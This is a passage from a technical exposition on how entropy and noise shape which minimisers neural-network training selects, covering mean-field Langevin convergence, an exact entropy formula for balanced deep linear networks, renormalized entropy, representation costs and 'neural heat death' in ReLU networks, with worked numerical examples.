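Entropy also solves a difficulty in training wide networks with one hidden layer. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) considers networks whose output is the average of N neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. The output depends only on the distribution m of weights across neurons, so training can be treated as a search over distributions. Under the paper's assumptions, the best loss with N neurons is within a constant times 1/N of the best loss over all distributions.

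This change of view makes the loss convex in the distribution m, because the output is linear in m and the squared error is convex in the output. A mixture of two distributions therefore never has a higher loss than the corresponding average of their losses. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute f(x) = x, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½. In a wide network where each neuron contributes uvx, placing half the neurons at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1) keeps the average of uv at 1 and the loss at zero.

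The entropy term makes the minimiser unique. The loss is convex but has many minimisers, because every distribution with an average uv of 1 has zero loss. The added term, T ∫ m log m, is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two distributions both minimised the free energy, their half-and-half mixture would have at most their average loss and more than their average entropy. Its free energy would then be below the minimum, which is impossible.

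The unique minimiser m* is again a Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−V/T). Here V(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes when a small fraction of neurons with weights θ joins the network. V depends on m* itself, so the equation has to be solved for consistency. In the example, add a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) per neuron and let q be the average of uv. Then

V = (q − 1)uv + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

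This is quadratic, so m* is a Gaussian, and its average of uv must equal q. For λ = 0.1 and T = 0.01, the solution is q ≈ 0.905. The neurons form a cloud centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.36 along the line u = v and 0.23 across it. The penalty keeps the slope below 1 (it would be 0.9 without noise). Reversing the signs of all the weights leaves the free energy unchanged. Because the minimiser is unique, the reversal must leave it unchanged too, so the cloud covers both branches of the hyperbola equally.

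### How fast the free energy falls

Mean-field Langevin dynamics trains such a network by gradient descent with equal random noise on every neuron, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, and independently Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the free energy approaches its minimum exponentially:

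F(m_t) − F(m*) ≤ exp(−2Tρt) [F(m_0) − F(m*)].

The constant ρ comes from the log-Sobolev inequality, KL(m‖g) ≤ I(m‖g)/(2ρ) for every m, where I(m‖g) = ∫ m |∇log(m/g)|². The inequality has to hold with the same ρ for every Gibbs distribution g = exp(−V/T)/Z that could arise during the dynamics. The proof starts from the fact that the free energy falls at the rate T²·I(m‖g). By the inequality, this rate is at least 2ρT²·KL(m‖g). Because the loss is convex, T·KL(m‖g) is at least the remaining gap F(m) − F(m*).

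For a quadratic well of curvature h, ρ is h/T, so the rate 2Tρ is 2h and does not depend on the temperature. Other landscapes can be far worse. Nitanda and colleagues treat V as a quadratic penalty plus a bounded part that comes from the data. A standard lemma multiplies ρ by exp(−R/T), where R is the range of the bounded part. With the penalty (λ/2)|θ|², the guaranteed rate becomes

2λ exp(−R/T).

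If R = 1, the exponential factor is e⁻¹⁰ at T = 0.1 and e⁻¹⁰⁰ at T = 0.01. Chizat shows that cooling slowly, with T = α/log t for a large enough α, reaches the lowest value of the loss itself. But with α = 1, the temperature reaches 0.01 only at time e¹⁰⁰.

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training can be much faster. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, found that close to equilibrium the rate depends on a different number, the Poincaré constant of m* alone, which is never smaller than its log-Sobolev constant. Their result doesn't cover the earlier stages of training.

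*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* avoids the log-Sobolev constant and applies to networks with several layers and finite width. Training starts from Gaussian weights, with a weight penalty matched to that Gaussian. The distribution of the weights can only move closer to the Gibbs distribution, which limits how far it can stray from the initial one. This keeps the gradients informative throughout training, and the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor at a rate that doesn't depend on T. The floor shrinks as T falls if the width grows at least in proportion to 1/T. The theorem bounds only the loss, which can settle long before the weights have spread along the zero-loss set.

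A network can learn useful features even though entropy favours spread-out neurons over specialised ones. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) shows this for targets that depend on a Gaussian input only through a few hidden directions. At low temperature, the neurons cluster around these directions despite the entropy term, with a sharp transition at a temperature of about 1. With M hidden directions, d inputs and n examples, the prediction error is of order Md/n up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially the best that any method can guarantee.

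### Coordinates and plentiful solutions

Entropy depends on the coordinates that describe the network. Suppose a positive weight w has two equally deep minima, at 1 and 10, each with curvature 1. At low temperature, Langevin dynamics makes them equally probable. If we train s = log w instead, the available functions and their losses stay the same, but a small change in s moves w ten times as far near w = 10 as near w = 1. The curvature at w = 10 therefore becomes 100, while the curvature at w = 1 stays 1. The minimum at w = 1 is then ten times as probable as the one at w = 10.

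Zhang and colleagues' entropy uses the determinant of the Hessian, which avoids this problem only when the change of coordinates preserves volume. Their claim that it avoids the problem therefore does not hold here, where the determinant changed by a factor of 100. A Bayesian posterior is unaffected if the prior density is converted along with the weights. Langevin dynamics does not make this correction, because its noise is equal in every direction of the chosen coordinates, which fixes the reference volume. Multiplying this reference volume by a constant only adds a constant to the entropy, as Shang and colleagues point out, so the preference for some minima over others comes from volume that varies from place to place.

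A function with many implementations can also be a bad solution. Suppose the true function has 100 implementations and a wrong function that fits all the training data has 10⁶. The wrong function is then 10,000 times as probable at every temperature, and only new data can reverse this. At T = 1/n, ten more examples that each add one unit of loss to the wrong function would be enough, since 10 exceeds ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. Deep linear networks with unbounded fibres are a natural example of entropy favouring useless functions.

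The evidence from small networks is more encouraging. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated the entropy of networks with 100% training accuracy at each level of test accuracy. The highest-entropy state had much higher test accuracy than a typically trained network, and its test accuracy rose with depth.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, characterise which functions are plentiful in wide networks of fixed depth with binary inputs. They measure a target's complexity by the negative log-probability, per neuron, that a network drawn from the prior approximates it. They prove that a Bayesian neural network can learn a family of targets from polynomially many examples exactly when this complexity grows polynomially with the number of inputs, which happens exactly when networks of polynomial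 width can compute the targets.

In one half of the proof, a small network computes the target, and a wide network copies it by replacing each neuron with many slightly noisy copies. Because the copies need not be exact, many weight settings work, so the target has an appreciable prior probability. Entropy is therefore a good guide when a small network can compute the target. The theorem concerns the Gibbs distribution, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training reaches it.

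## An exact case: linear networks with balanced weights

Computing the Boltzmann entropy of a function is infeasible for most networks, but Menon and Yu derived an exact formula for deep linear networks. The formula makes it possible to check by hand which minimisers entropy favours.

### Filling in a matrix

A deep linear network has N layers, each a d × d matrix, with no nonlinear step between them. It computes f(x) = Xx, where

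X = W_N ··· W₂W₁.

The network has Nd² weights, but its output depends only on the d² entries of X. Extra layers change how training moves X but don't enlarge the set of functions the network can compute. The two-weight model f(x) = uvx is the case N = 2, d = 1.

A standard task for these networks is matrix completion, in which some entries of a matrix are known and the rest have to be guessed. The loss is

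L(X) = ½ Σ (X_ij − a_ij)²,

where the sum covers only the known entries a_ij. The other entries can take any value without changing the loss. The smallest example, from Menon, is a 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both known to be 1. Every matrix with rows (1, b) and (c, 1) has zero loss.

The low-rank matrices among these are especially interesting. Any square matrix acts as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In the example, the rank is 1 if bc = 1, and otherwise it is 2. For instance, the matrix of all ones has singular values 2 and 0.

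### Balanced weights

The weights are balanced if every pair of neighbouring layers satisfies

W_{p+1}ᵀW_{p+1} = W_pW_pᵀ.

In the two-weight model, balance means that u² = v². In general, it means that every layer stretches by the same factors, σ₁^(1/N), …, σ_d^(1/N), and that each layer's output axes line up with the next layer's input axes.

Gradient flow preserves balance, as Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved. By the chain rule, layer p moves at the rate

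dW_p/dt = −(W_N ··· W_{p+1})ᵀ L′(X) (W_{p−1} ··· W₁)ᵀ,

where L′(X) is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of X. Multiplying on the right by W_pᵀ gives −(W_N ··· W_{p+1})ᵀ L′(X) (W_p ··· W₁)ᵀ. Multiplying the rate for layer p + 1 on the left by W_{p+1}ᵀ gives exactly the same matrix. Adding the transposes shows that W_pW_pᵀ and W_{p+1}ᵀW_{p+1} change at the same rate, so their difference, the imbalance, stays constant whatever the loss is. This is the matrix version of the conserved quantity u² − v².

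Random starting weights are almost never exactly balanced. But the imbalance is quadratic in the weights, so small starting weights are nearly balanced. Two scalar weights of size about 0.01, for example, have an imbalance of order 10⁻⁴, which gradient flow does not change.

Weight decay removes the imbalance altogether. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, prove that if X has full rank, the weights in its fibre with the smallest squared size are exactly the balanced ones. On the hyperbola uv = 1, these are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They also show that the imbalance shrinks like e^(−2t) under the flow that stays within the fibre and lowers half the squared size of the weights as fast as possible. Starting from (4, ¼), u² − v² falls from 15.9 to 2.2 in one unit of time. In ordinary training with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size, the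 loss leaves the imbalance unchanged, and the penalty makes it decay like e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, it halves about every 35 units of time.

### The entropy formula

Many balanced settings give the same X. Between any two layers, one can insert a rotation and its inverse, replacing W₂ by W₂Qᵀ and W₁ by QW₁, and the product stays the same. There are N − 1 gaps between layers, so the balanced weights behind one X form a set with N − 1 free rotations. This set is bounded, unlike the full fibre, and Menon and Yu's entropy S(X) is the logarithm of its volume. When the singular values of X are all different and none of them is zero, this works out as

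S(X) = (N − 1) log c_d + ½ Σ_{i<j} log [(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) / (σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))].

The constant c_d is the volume of the set of all d × d rotations and reflections, which appears once for each gap. It is the same for every X, so it does not affect selection.

The fractions measure how far the weights move when the inserted rotations turn. Take N = 2 and d = 2. Turning Q by a small angle α moves the weights by a distance α√(2(σ₁ + σ₂)), so the balanced weights lie on two circles of radius √(2(σ₁ + σ₂)), one for rotations and one for reflections. The fraction in the formula is (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(σ₁ − σ₂) = σ₁ + σ₂, and the entropy is

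S(X) = ½ log(σ₁ + σ₂) + constant.

In deeper networks, rotations in neighbouring gaps both move the layer between them, so their effects overlap. For a pair of singular values σᵢ and σⱼ in a network with N = 3, let a = σᵢ^(2/3) and b = σⱼ^(2/3). The squared volume factor is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a + b, −√(ab)) and (−√(ab), a + b), which is a² + ab + b² = (a³ − b³)/(a − b), as in the formula. Menon and Yu diagonalise the corresponding matrix for every depth.

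The fraction is a sum of N positive terms of this kind, so it is finite even when σᵢ = σⱼ. It increases with both singular values, so matrices with larger singular values have higher entropy. For example, multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix by 2 at N = 2 adds ½ log 2, or about 0.35, to its entropy.

### How noise along equivalent weights becomes a drift

Entropy affects training only if noise moves the weights along these sets. Menon models this with a Riemannian Langevin equation, which is Langevin dynamics on a curved surface, here the set of balanced weights. He splits the noise into a part that moves the weights among settings with the same X and a part that changes X, and gives each part its own strength. With only the first part switched on, X follows a smooth path with no randomness, but the path descends the free energy

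F(X) = L(X) − T S(X)

and not the loss alone.

A random walk on a circle shows where the extra term comes from. A kick of length ε tangent to a circle of radius r ends at distance √(r² + ε²) from the centre, which is about r + ε²/(2r). Kicks in either direction increase the radius, so these shifts do not cancel. At temperature T the mean squared kick over a time Δt is 2TΔt, so the radius grows at the rate T/r. The entropy here is the logarithm of the circumference, which has slope 1/r, so the drift is T times the slope of the entropy.

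In the network with N = 2 and d = 2, the squared radius is 2(σ₁ + σ₂), so the noise makes σ₁ + σ₂ grow at the constant rate T. It scales all the weights together, so σ₁/σ₂ doesn't change and X gets no closer to rank one as it grows.

Menon says that this noise corresponds loosely to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. It does not model minibatch noise, finite step sizes or random starting weights.

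### Equal singular values

Chen and colleagues solved for the minimisers of the free energy when the loss depends only on the singular values and has the form g(Σ f(σᵢ)), with g non-decreasing and f convex. The free energy then has exactly one equilibrium in the singular values, where they all equal the same number σ*. The corresponding matrices are σ* times any rotation or reflection.

For L = ½ Σ σᵢ², the value is

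σ* = √[(T/2)(d − 1)(1 − 1/N)].

With N = 2, d = 2 and an inverse temperature of 100, so T = 0.01, each singular value is 0.05 at equilibrium. The free energy is ½(σ₁² + σ₂²) − (T/2) log(σ₁ + σ₂). Setting its derivatives to zero gives σ₁ = σ₂ = T/(2(σ₁ + σ₂)), so σ*² = T/4 = 0.0025. Without noise the minimiser is the zero matrix. The entropy keeps both singular values above zero, and they shrink in proportion to √T as the noise falls. Chen and colleagues also give the speed of approach to this equilibrium. Near it, the difference between the singular values decays at a rate of 0.1, half as fast as an error in their common size.

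This loss has only one minimiser, so it cannot show how small noise selects among minima. Changing the loss to ½ Σ max(0, σᵢ − 1)² makes every matrix whose singular values are at most 1 a minimiser, including the zero matrix and many matrices of rank one. For N = 2 and d = 2, the free energy is lowest where both singular values satisfy σ − 1 = T/(4σ), which gives σ ≈ 1.0025 at T = 0.01. As T goes to zero, both singular values tend to 1, so entropy selects the rotations and reflections, which have full rank.

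### Why the singular values do not repel

The result surprised Chen and colleagues because the formula resembles ones from random matrix theory, the study of matrices with random entries, where eigenvalues repel each other. The 2 × 2 Hermitian matrices (the complex counterpart of symmetric ones) with given eigenvalues x₁ and x₂ form a sphere with a radius proportional to |x₁ − x₂|. Their entropy is 2 log|x₁ − x₂| plus a constant. If the eigenvalues are equal, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and a change of axes leaves it unchanged, so the sphere shrinks to a point and the entropy is minus infinity. With the loss ½(x₁² + x₂²) and T = 0.01, the free energy is lowest when the eigenvalues are 0.1 and −0.1, because the entropy keeps them apart.

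The balanced weights behave differently because the rotations act between the layers. If both layers are the identity matrix, inserting a rotation Q turns them into Qᵀ and Q. The product is still the identity, but the weights have moved, so the circle doesn't shrink when the singular values coincide. The numerator and denominator of the formula both go to zero, but their ratio stays finite. For N > 2, entropy pushes a smaller singular value up harder than a larger one, which brings them together.

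Repulsion spreads a large number of eigenvalues over an interval, as in Wigner's semicircle law. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the singular values of a very wide linear network instead all stay at a single value.

### Does entropy explain low rank?

In numerical experiments, linear networks tend to fill in a matrix's missing entries so that the completed matrix has low rank. Menon reports that in his experiments with Cohen and Veraszto on the 2 × 2 example, gradient flow from random starting points moved towards rank-one solutions, which clustered around the matrix of all ones. In another study of matrix completion, the effective rank stayed constant for long periods and then suddenly dropped by one.

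The only noise in these runs was rounding error. Menon suggests that this error may be enough to select a minimiser through the entropy. Menon and Yu conjecture that the minima gradient descent reaches are the limits of the free-energy minimisers as T goes to zero.

The entropy formula is hard to reconcile with this. For the 2 × 2 example with b = c, the entropies without their constants are:

| b = c | Singular values | Entropy, N = 2 | Entropy, N = 4 |
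|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identity) | 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 1 (all ones) | 2, 0 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 11, 9 | 1.50 | 2.42 |

At N = 2 the identity and the matrix of all ones have the same entropy, and at N = 4 the identity, which has full rank, has the higher entropy. Matrices with large values of b have higher entropy than either, because the entropy grows without limit as b increases while the loss stays at zero. The free energy therefore has no minimum at any positive temperature, so the conjecture can't hold for this example as it stands.

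Weight decay restores a minimum. The squared size of balanced weights is N Σ σᵢ^(2/N), so for N = 2 the penalty is λ(σ₁ + σ₂). Every completion has σ₁ + σ₂ ≥ 2, with equality whenever b = c lies between −1 and 1. The entropy depends only on the same sum, so the identity and the matrix of all ones still have the same free energy. For N = 4 the penalty is 2λ(√σ₁ + √σ₂), which is 4λ for the identity and 2.83λ for the matrix of all ones. The matrix of all ones has the lowest penalty of any completion, tied with b = c = −1. Weight decay therefore selects rank one here, while entropy favours the identity.

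A preference for low rank does appear if noise also moves X. The long-run probability of a region then depends on its volume as well as on the free energy, and this volume comes from distances between weights. In a network of width 1, the balanced weights are all equal to σ^(1/N), and they trace a line of length √N σ^(1/N) as σ grows from zero. The volume per unit of σ is therefore proportional to σ^(−(1−1/N)), which grows without bound near zero. At N = 2, 10% of the line between σ = 0 and σ = 1 has σ below 0.01, and at N = 10 it is 63%. (Menon and Yu print the exponent in their general volume formula with the opposite sign, but their own definition of distance gives the negative one.)

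For N = 2 and d = 2, the entropy contributes a factor of √(σ₁ + σ₂) to the probability density. The curved volume contributes 1/[√(σ₁σ₂)(σ₁ + σ₂)] relative to ordinary volume in the space of matrices. Their product is

1/√(σ₁σ₂(σ₁ + σ₂)),

so the volume more than cancels the entropy, and the density is highest near matrices of low rank. In the 2 × 2 example with slight weight decay, the limit as T goes to zero spreads over the line b = c between about −1 and 1, with density proportional to 1/√(1 − b²). Half of the probability has |b| above 0.71, but only about 9% has |b| above 0.99. This is a mild preference, much weaker than the clustering in the experiments. It also assumes noise that keeps the weights balanced, and noise over whole fibres gives a different preference.

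Gradient flow favours low rank in another way, even without noise. For a given slope of the loss, a singular value σ of X changes at a rate proportional to Nσ^(2−2/N), so a singular value close to zero is slow to move away from it. A value of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than a value of 1 at N = 2, and about 4,000 times more slowly at N = 10. This fits the long periods of constant rank in the experiments, but it doesn't prove where the flow ends.

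Gradient flow converges from every balanced, full-rank starting point in such tasks, but Chen and colleagues say that there is no method for identifying the limit, even for 2 × 2 matrices. Some starting points lead to full rank. If X starts as a diagonal matrix with positive entries, it stays diagonal, and in the 2 × 2 example it ends at the identity. It is still not known why typical starting points lead to low rank.

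## When the set of equivalent weights is unbounded

Ordinary noise moves the weights of a linear network over the whole fibre instead of keeping them balanced. In most networks the fibre has infinite volume, and infinite volumes can't be compared directly. To compare them, Portilheiro and colleagues add weight decay, which makes the volumes finite, and then let the weight decay go to zero.

### Why the weights never settle

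In the two-weight model f(x) = uvx, multiplying u by any positive factor and dividing v by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry is non-compact because the factor has no upper limit. Rotations between balanced layers are a compact symmetry, since a full turn returns the weights to their starting values.

On the branch where both weights are positive, let w = uv, which determines the function, and a = ½ log(u/v), which determines the position along the hyperbola. Raising a by 1 multiplies u by e and divides v by e. Since du dv = dw da, the unnormalized Gibbs density in these coordinates is exp(−(w − 1)²/(2T)), which does not depend on a. Every interval of a of length 1 therefore has the same mass, and there are infinitely many of them, so Z is infinite and Langevin dynamics has no stationary distribution.

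Flatness pulls the weights back toward (1, 1), because the valley narrows away from that point, but the pull is too weak to confine them. At low temperature the density along the curve falls like 1/u for large u, so the stretches from u = 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and from 100 to 1,000 each have the same mass. The weights keep returning to the flat part of the valley, but the share of time they spend in any bounded region goes to zero.

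Weight decay stops this. The penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) equals λ|w| cosh(2a), which grows exponentially with distance along the curve. With λ/T = 0.01 and w = 1, it reaches T at about u = 14 and v = 0.07, and the mass beyond that point is small. Integrating over a gives the probability density of the function:

p(w) ∝ exp(−ℓ(w)/T) K₀(λ|w|/T),

where ℓ(w) is the loss as a function of w and K₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function. For small z, K₀(z) is about log(1/z) + 0.12. For large z, it is about e^(−z)√(π/(2z)). Weight decay enters only through the ratio λ/T, so the result of sending both to zero depends on which goes first.

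### Cooling first: the representation cost

If T goes to zero while λ stays fixed, the argument of K₀ becomes large and its exponential factor dominates. The probability then concentrates where ℓ(w) + λ|w| is lowest. Here |w| is the smallest value of (u² + v²)/2 on the hyperbola uv = w, reached at the balanced weights. More generally, Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the representation cost of a function as the lowest weight penalty of any weights that compute it.

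Sending λ to zero afterwards selects, among the functions with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest penalty. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ has to fit a single example with input (2, 1) and target 2. With w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, every perfect fit satisfies 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The penalty |w₁| + |w₂| is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (0, 2), 1.33 at (⅔, ⅔) and 1 at (1, 0), which is the minimum over all perfect fits. This order of limits therefore selects a function that does not depend on x₂.

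*Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) studies such costs for several linear architectures. For a fully connected linear network with L layers, the cost is the squared size of the balanced weights. Averaged over the layers, it equals the sum of σᵢ^(2/L), where σᵢ are the singular values. With two layers this is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 costs 1.1 at L = 2, 1.63 at L = 10 and 1.95 at L = 100. As L grows, the cost tends to the matrix's rank, 2.

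The cost also stops being convex when L is greater than 2. At L = 4, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have cost 1, but their average has cost 1.41. Ongie and Parhi prove a similar result for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), when the network has more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs. They also show that multiplying a function by c multiplies its cost by c^(2/L), because each layer can absorb a factor of c^(1/L). Doubling the output of a ten-layer network therefore raises its cost by only 15%.

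For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) gives a simple form of the cost. It is the smallest sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights, over all networks that compute the function and whose hidden units each have an incoming weight vector of length 1.

Several solutions can tie for the lowest representation cost, as in the 2 × 2 matrix completion example. Portilheiro and colleagues compute the next term in the low-temperature expansion, and for two-layer networks this term gives the same density as for balanced weights. At low temperature, weight decay keeps the weights so close to balance that the rest of the fibre hardly affects the density.

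### Removing weight decay first: the renormalized entropy

Now keep T fixed and let λ go to zero. The argument of K₀ becomes small, so

p(w) ∝ exp(−ℓ(w)/T) [log(T/λ) + log(1/|w|) + 0.12].

As λ/T shrinks, the first term in the brackets grows without limit and is the same for every w, so the preference for small w gradually disappears. The bracket is 1.42 times as large for w = 1 as for w = 4 at λ/T = 0.01, and 1.11 times as large at λ/T = 10⁻⁶. In the limit, p(w) is proportional to exp(−ℓ(w)/T), as it would be if w itself were the weight.

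Portilheiro and colleagues divide the volume of each fibre by the diverging factor that all fibres share, which is log(T/λ) here. The logarithm of the result is the renormalized entropy. It is the same for every function in this model, and also in wider and deeper diagonal networks, where each input has its own chain of weights.

Linear networks give a different result. If f(x) = UVᵀx, we can replace U by UC and V by V(C⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix C without changing W = UVᵀ. For 2 × 2 matrices, most of the volume comes from choices of C that stretch one hidden direction and shrink the perpendicular one, both about as far as weight decay allows. This volume grows like T/λ, much faster than a logarithm. The singular values move the points at which weight decay cuts it off, which multiplies the volume by a factor that survives the division by T/λ. The factor is

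Ω(W) = the average of 1/|Wq| over all unit vectors q.

If the singular values are (1, 1), then |Wq| = 1 for every q and Ω = 1. If they are (0.1, 1), then 1/|Wq| ranges from 1 to 10 and averages about 2.35. For (0.01, 1) the average is about 3.8, so it grows only slowly as the matrix approaches rank one. The low-temperature density for balanced weights favours (0.1, 1) over (1, 1) more strongly, by a factor of 4.3 rather than 2.35, before the penalty itself is included.

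The loss can still outweigh the entropy. Suppose the target is the identity matrix and the loss is half the squared distance to it. The diagonal matrix with entries (0.1, 1) then has a loss of 0.405. At T = 0.2, the entropy raises this matrix's density relative to the identity from 0.13 to 0.31. Among n × n matrices, the entropy favours those whose ⌊n/2⌋ smallest singular values have a product close to zero, that is, those that shrink ⌊n/2⌋-dimensional volumes.

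These limits require a loss that grows in every direction of function space. The example with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 violates this condition because its loss is zero along a line of functions. As weight decay vanishes, most of the probability moves to fits with coefficients of order T/λ, because far more of the line lies there. The distribution over functions therefore has no limit, and the renormalized entropy cannot be used to select among the perfect fits. Networks with more weights than examples often have this problem. Cooling first avoids it, because the representation cost always penalises large coefficients.

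### Fixing the scaling instead

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, deal with the infinite volume by keeping only one representative of each function. For w > 0 they choose the balanced point u = v and derive a density over w from the geometry around it. In effect, they measure the volume of a thin band around the line u = v, where |u² − v²|/2 is below some small δ. On the hyperbola for w, the band has length about δ/w in a, so smaller values of w get more volume.

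The result depends on the choice of band, which is an extra assumption. A band that keeps the ratio u/v within fixed limits surrounds the same line, but it covers the same range of a on every hyperbola, so it favors none of them. Aladrah and colleagues justify their choice by aligning the constraint with the direction of the scaling symmetry, so that only the geometry of the fibres affects the result. Portilheiro and colleagues have to choose a penalty, which can also affect the entropy. They argue for penalizing the squared size of the weights because unconfined Langevin noise spreads the weights as a Gaussian.

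With the loss left out, three ways of counting the weights give the following densities:

| Weights counted | Density at w = 0.1 relative to w = 1 |
|---|---|
| The whole hyperbola, as weight decay vanishes | 1 |
| The balanced line u = v, by its length | 3.2 |
| The band of Aladrah and colleagues | 10 |

The density 1/w corresponds to adding T log w to the loss. Aladrah and colleagues give half this, (T/2) log w, which omits the change of variables from length along the line to w. The integral of 1/w diverges near w = 0, so this density would put all the probability there if no other term prevented it. Both versions favour sparse solutions, but the renormalized entropy of a diagonal network does not.

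Their experiments use SGD, and balance is a better description of SGD than of Langevin dynamics. In one experiment, a ReLU network with 16 hidden units learned to copy a second network from batches of 8 examples with noisy targets. The ratio of outgoing to incoming weight size started between 0 and 4 across the units and had converged to 1 in every unit after about 30,000 steps. Langevin noise would have made these ratios keep spreading. The difference comes from how minibatch noise breaks the scaling symmetry.

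The tests of sparsity are harder to interpret. In one, the network had to recover 64 coefficients, of which three were nonzero, from 32 noisy measurements. A model that represented each coefficient as a product of two weights found the three, and a model that learned the coefficients directly did not. But the weights started at about 10⁻⁴, and gradient flow is slow to move products of such small weights away from zero, so it could produce sparse solutions without any noise. The experiment therefore does not show whether the sparsity came from the noise or from the small initial weights.

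### Neural heat death

In ReLU networks, all the probability can concentrate on a single function. If every weight into a second hidden layer is negative, that layer receives only zeros or negative numbers, and the network outputs zero for every input. These dead networks fill a region of weight space with positive volume, whereas the weights that fit a set of targets lie in a thin region around a curved surface.

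Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function tends to 1 as λ goes to zero at fixed T, and call this neural heat death. The proof compares how two regions grow. Weight decay alone would make every weight Gaussian with variance T/λ, so we can write the weights as √(T/λ) ξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. The Gibbs distribution multiplies the probability of each ξ by exp(−ℓ(f)/T).

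If ξ is dead, it remains dead after any rescaling, so its factor is exp(−ℓ(0)/T) for every λ. Otherwise, the output of a network with D layers grows in proportion to (T/λ)^(D/2) as λ → 0, so the loss goes to infinity and the factor goes to zero. Only the dead networks are left in the limit, even though their loss is higher than that of the best fit.

The volumes show the same effect. In a network with N weights, the dead region has a volume proportional to (T/λ)^(N/2). If the layers are equally wide, the volume per function outside the dead region grows only like a power of log(T/λ).

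The probability of a dead unit can be calculated directly for a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, ux), trained on the input 1 with target 1. The unit is dead on positive inputs when u is negative, which is half of the (u, v) plane, and the loss there is ½. At T = 0.2, the dead half has 59% of the probability at λ = 0.01, 89% at λ = 0.001 and 98% at λ = 0.0001. At T = 0.02, it reaches 50% only when λ falls to about 10⁻¹³. Heat death is therefore a risk when the temperature is not small compared with the loss of the zero function, but at low temperatures it requires extremely weak weight decay.

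The theorem has two main conditions:

- The dead region must have positive volume. This holds for ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers or with biases (constant offsets) in the hidden units. It fails for leaky ReLU units, which still respond to negative inputs.
- The loss must go to infinity when any nonzero function is scaled up. With squared error on a finite training set, this holds for every function that is nonzero on some training input, and the conclusion is that the outputs on the training inputs go to zero.

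Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, violates the second condition when the network can classify every training example correctly. Scaling up a correct classifier sends its loss to zero, so its factor goes to 1. The odds of a correct classifier against a dead network then tend to the ratio of their shares among Gaussian random weights, multiplied by exp(ℓ(0)/T). With ten classes and T = 0.1, that multiplier is 10¹⁰, which can easily outweigh a larger share for dead networks.

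Entropy also acts on networks that are not dead. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and d inputs, Portilheiro and colleagues write each unit as a size rᵢ times a unit with incoming weights of length 1. The entropy of the function contains the term −(d − 1) Σ log|rᵢ|. Changing the direction of a small unit's incoming weights has little effect on the output, so many of its settings compute nearly the same function. With ten inputs, halving the size of one unit multiplies the density by 2⁹ = 512.

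### Training without weight decay

Many training runs use no weight decay, and then the weights have no resting distribution. The functions they compute can still settle. Without a loss, Langevin noise would spread every weight with a variance of about 2Tt after time t. Weight decay would give the variance T/λ at equilibrium. Training for a time t without weight decay should therefore resemble equilibrium with

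λ_eff ≈ 1/(2t).

This works only if the weights reach equilibrium faster than λ_eff falls. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that they do in diagonal networks, for any convex, smooth loss that grows in every direction of w. Once the weights are rescaled by their spread, the time they need to reach equilibrium has a bound that does not depend on the spread. The equilibrium changes only logarithmically with the spread, so the weights keep up with it. The distribution over functions converges to the limit obtained by removing weight decay first, with an error of at most a constant divided by √(log t).

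This guarantee is very weak in practice, because log t has to quadruple to halve the bound. A run of length 10⁴ would need to continue to 10¹⁶.

In simulations, Portilheiro and colleagues trained a diagonal network with two coefficients and targets (1, −1) at T = 0.2. They ran 512 copies without weight decay and 512 at each of λ = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, up to t = 10⁴. Without weight decay, the distributions of the coefficients approached the predicted bell curves around their targets, with variance T. At intermediate times, the formula with λ_eff fitted better than the limit. Under that formula, the ratio of the density at w = 0.1 to the density at w = 1 is still 27% above its limiting value at t = 10⁴, but this difference is too small to show in the overall distribution of 512 runs.

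For linear networks, Portilheiro and colleagues used 4 × 4 matrices, the identity as the target, the same temperature and the same values of λ, with 2,048 runs for the case without weight decay. The smaller singular values shifted towards zero, as the renormalized entropy predicts. The distribution based on the loss alone did not fit the results. They conjecture, but have not proved, that their theorem extends to these networks.

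The ReLU simulation used a network with three hidden layers of three units and 24 weights. The inputs were −1 and 1, with targets 0.5 and 1. The temperature was again 0.2, and each of the same five values of λ had 512 runs up to t = 320. Without weight decay, the share of networks with zero output rose towards 1, and the average loss rose with it. With weight decay, the share of networks with zero output at the end agreed with the Gibbs distribution.

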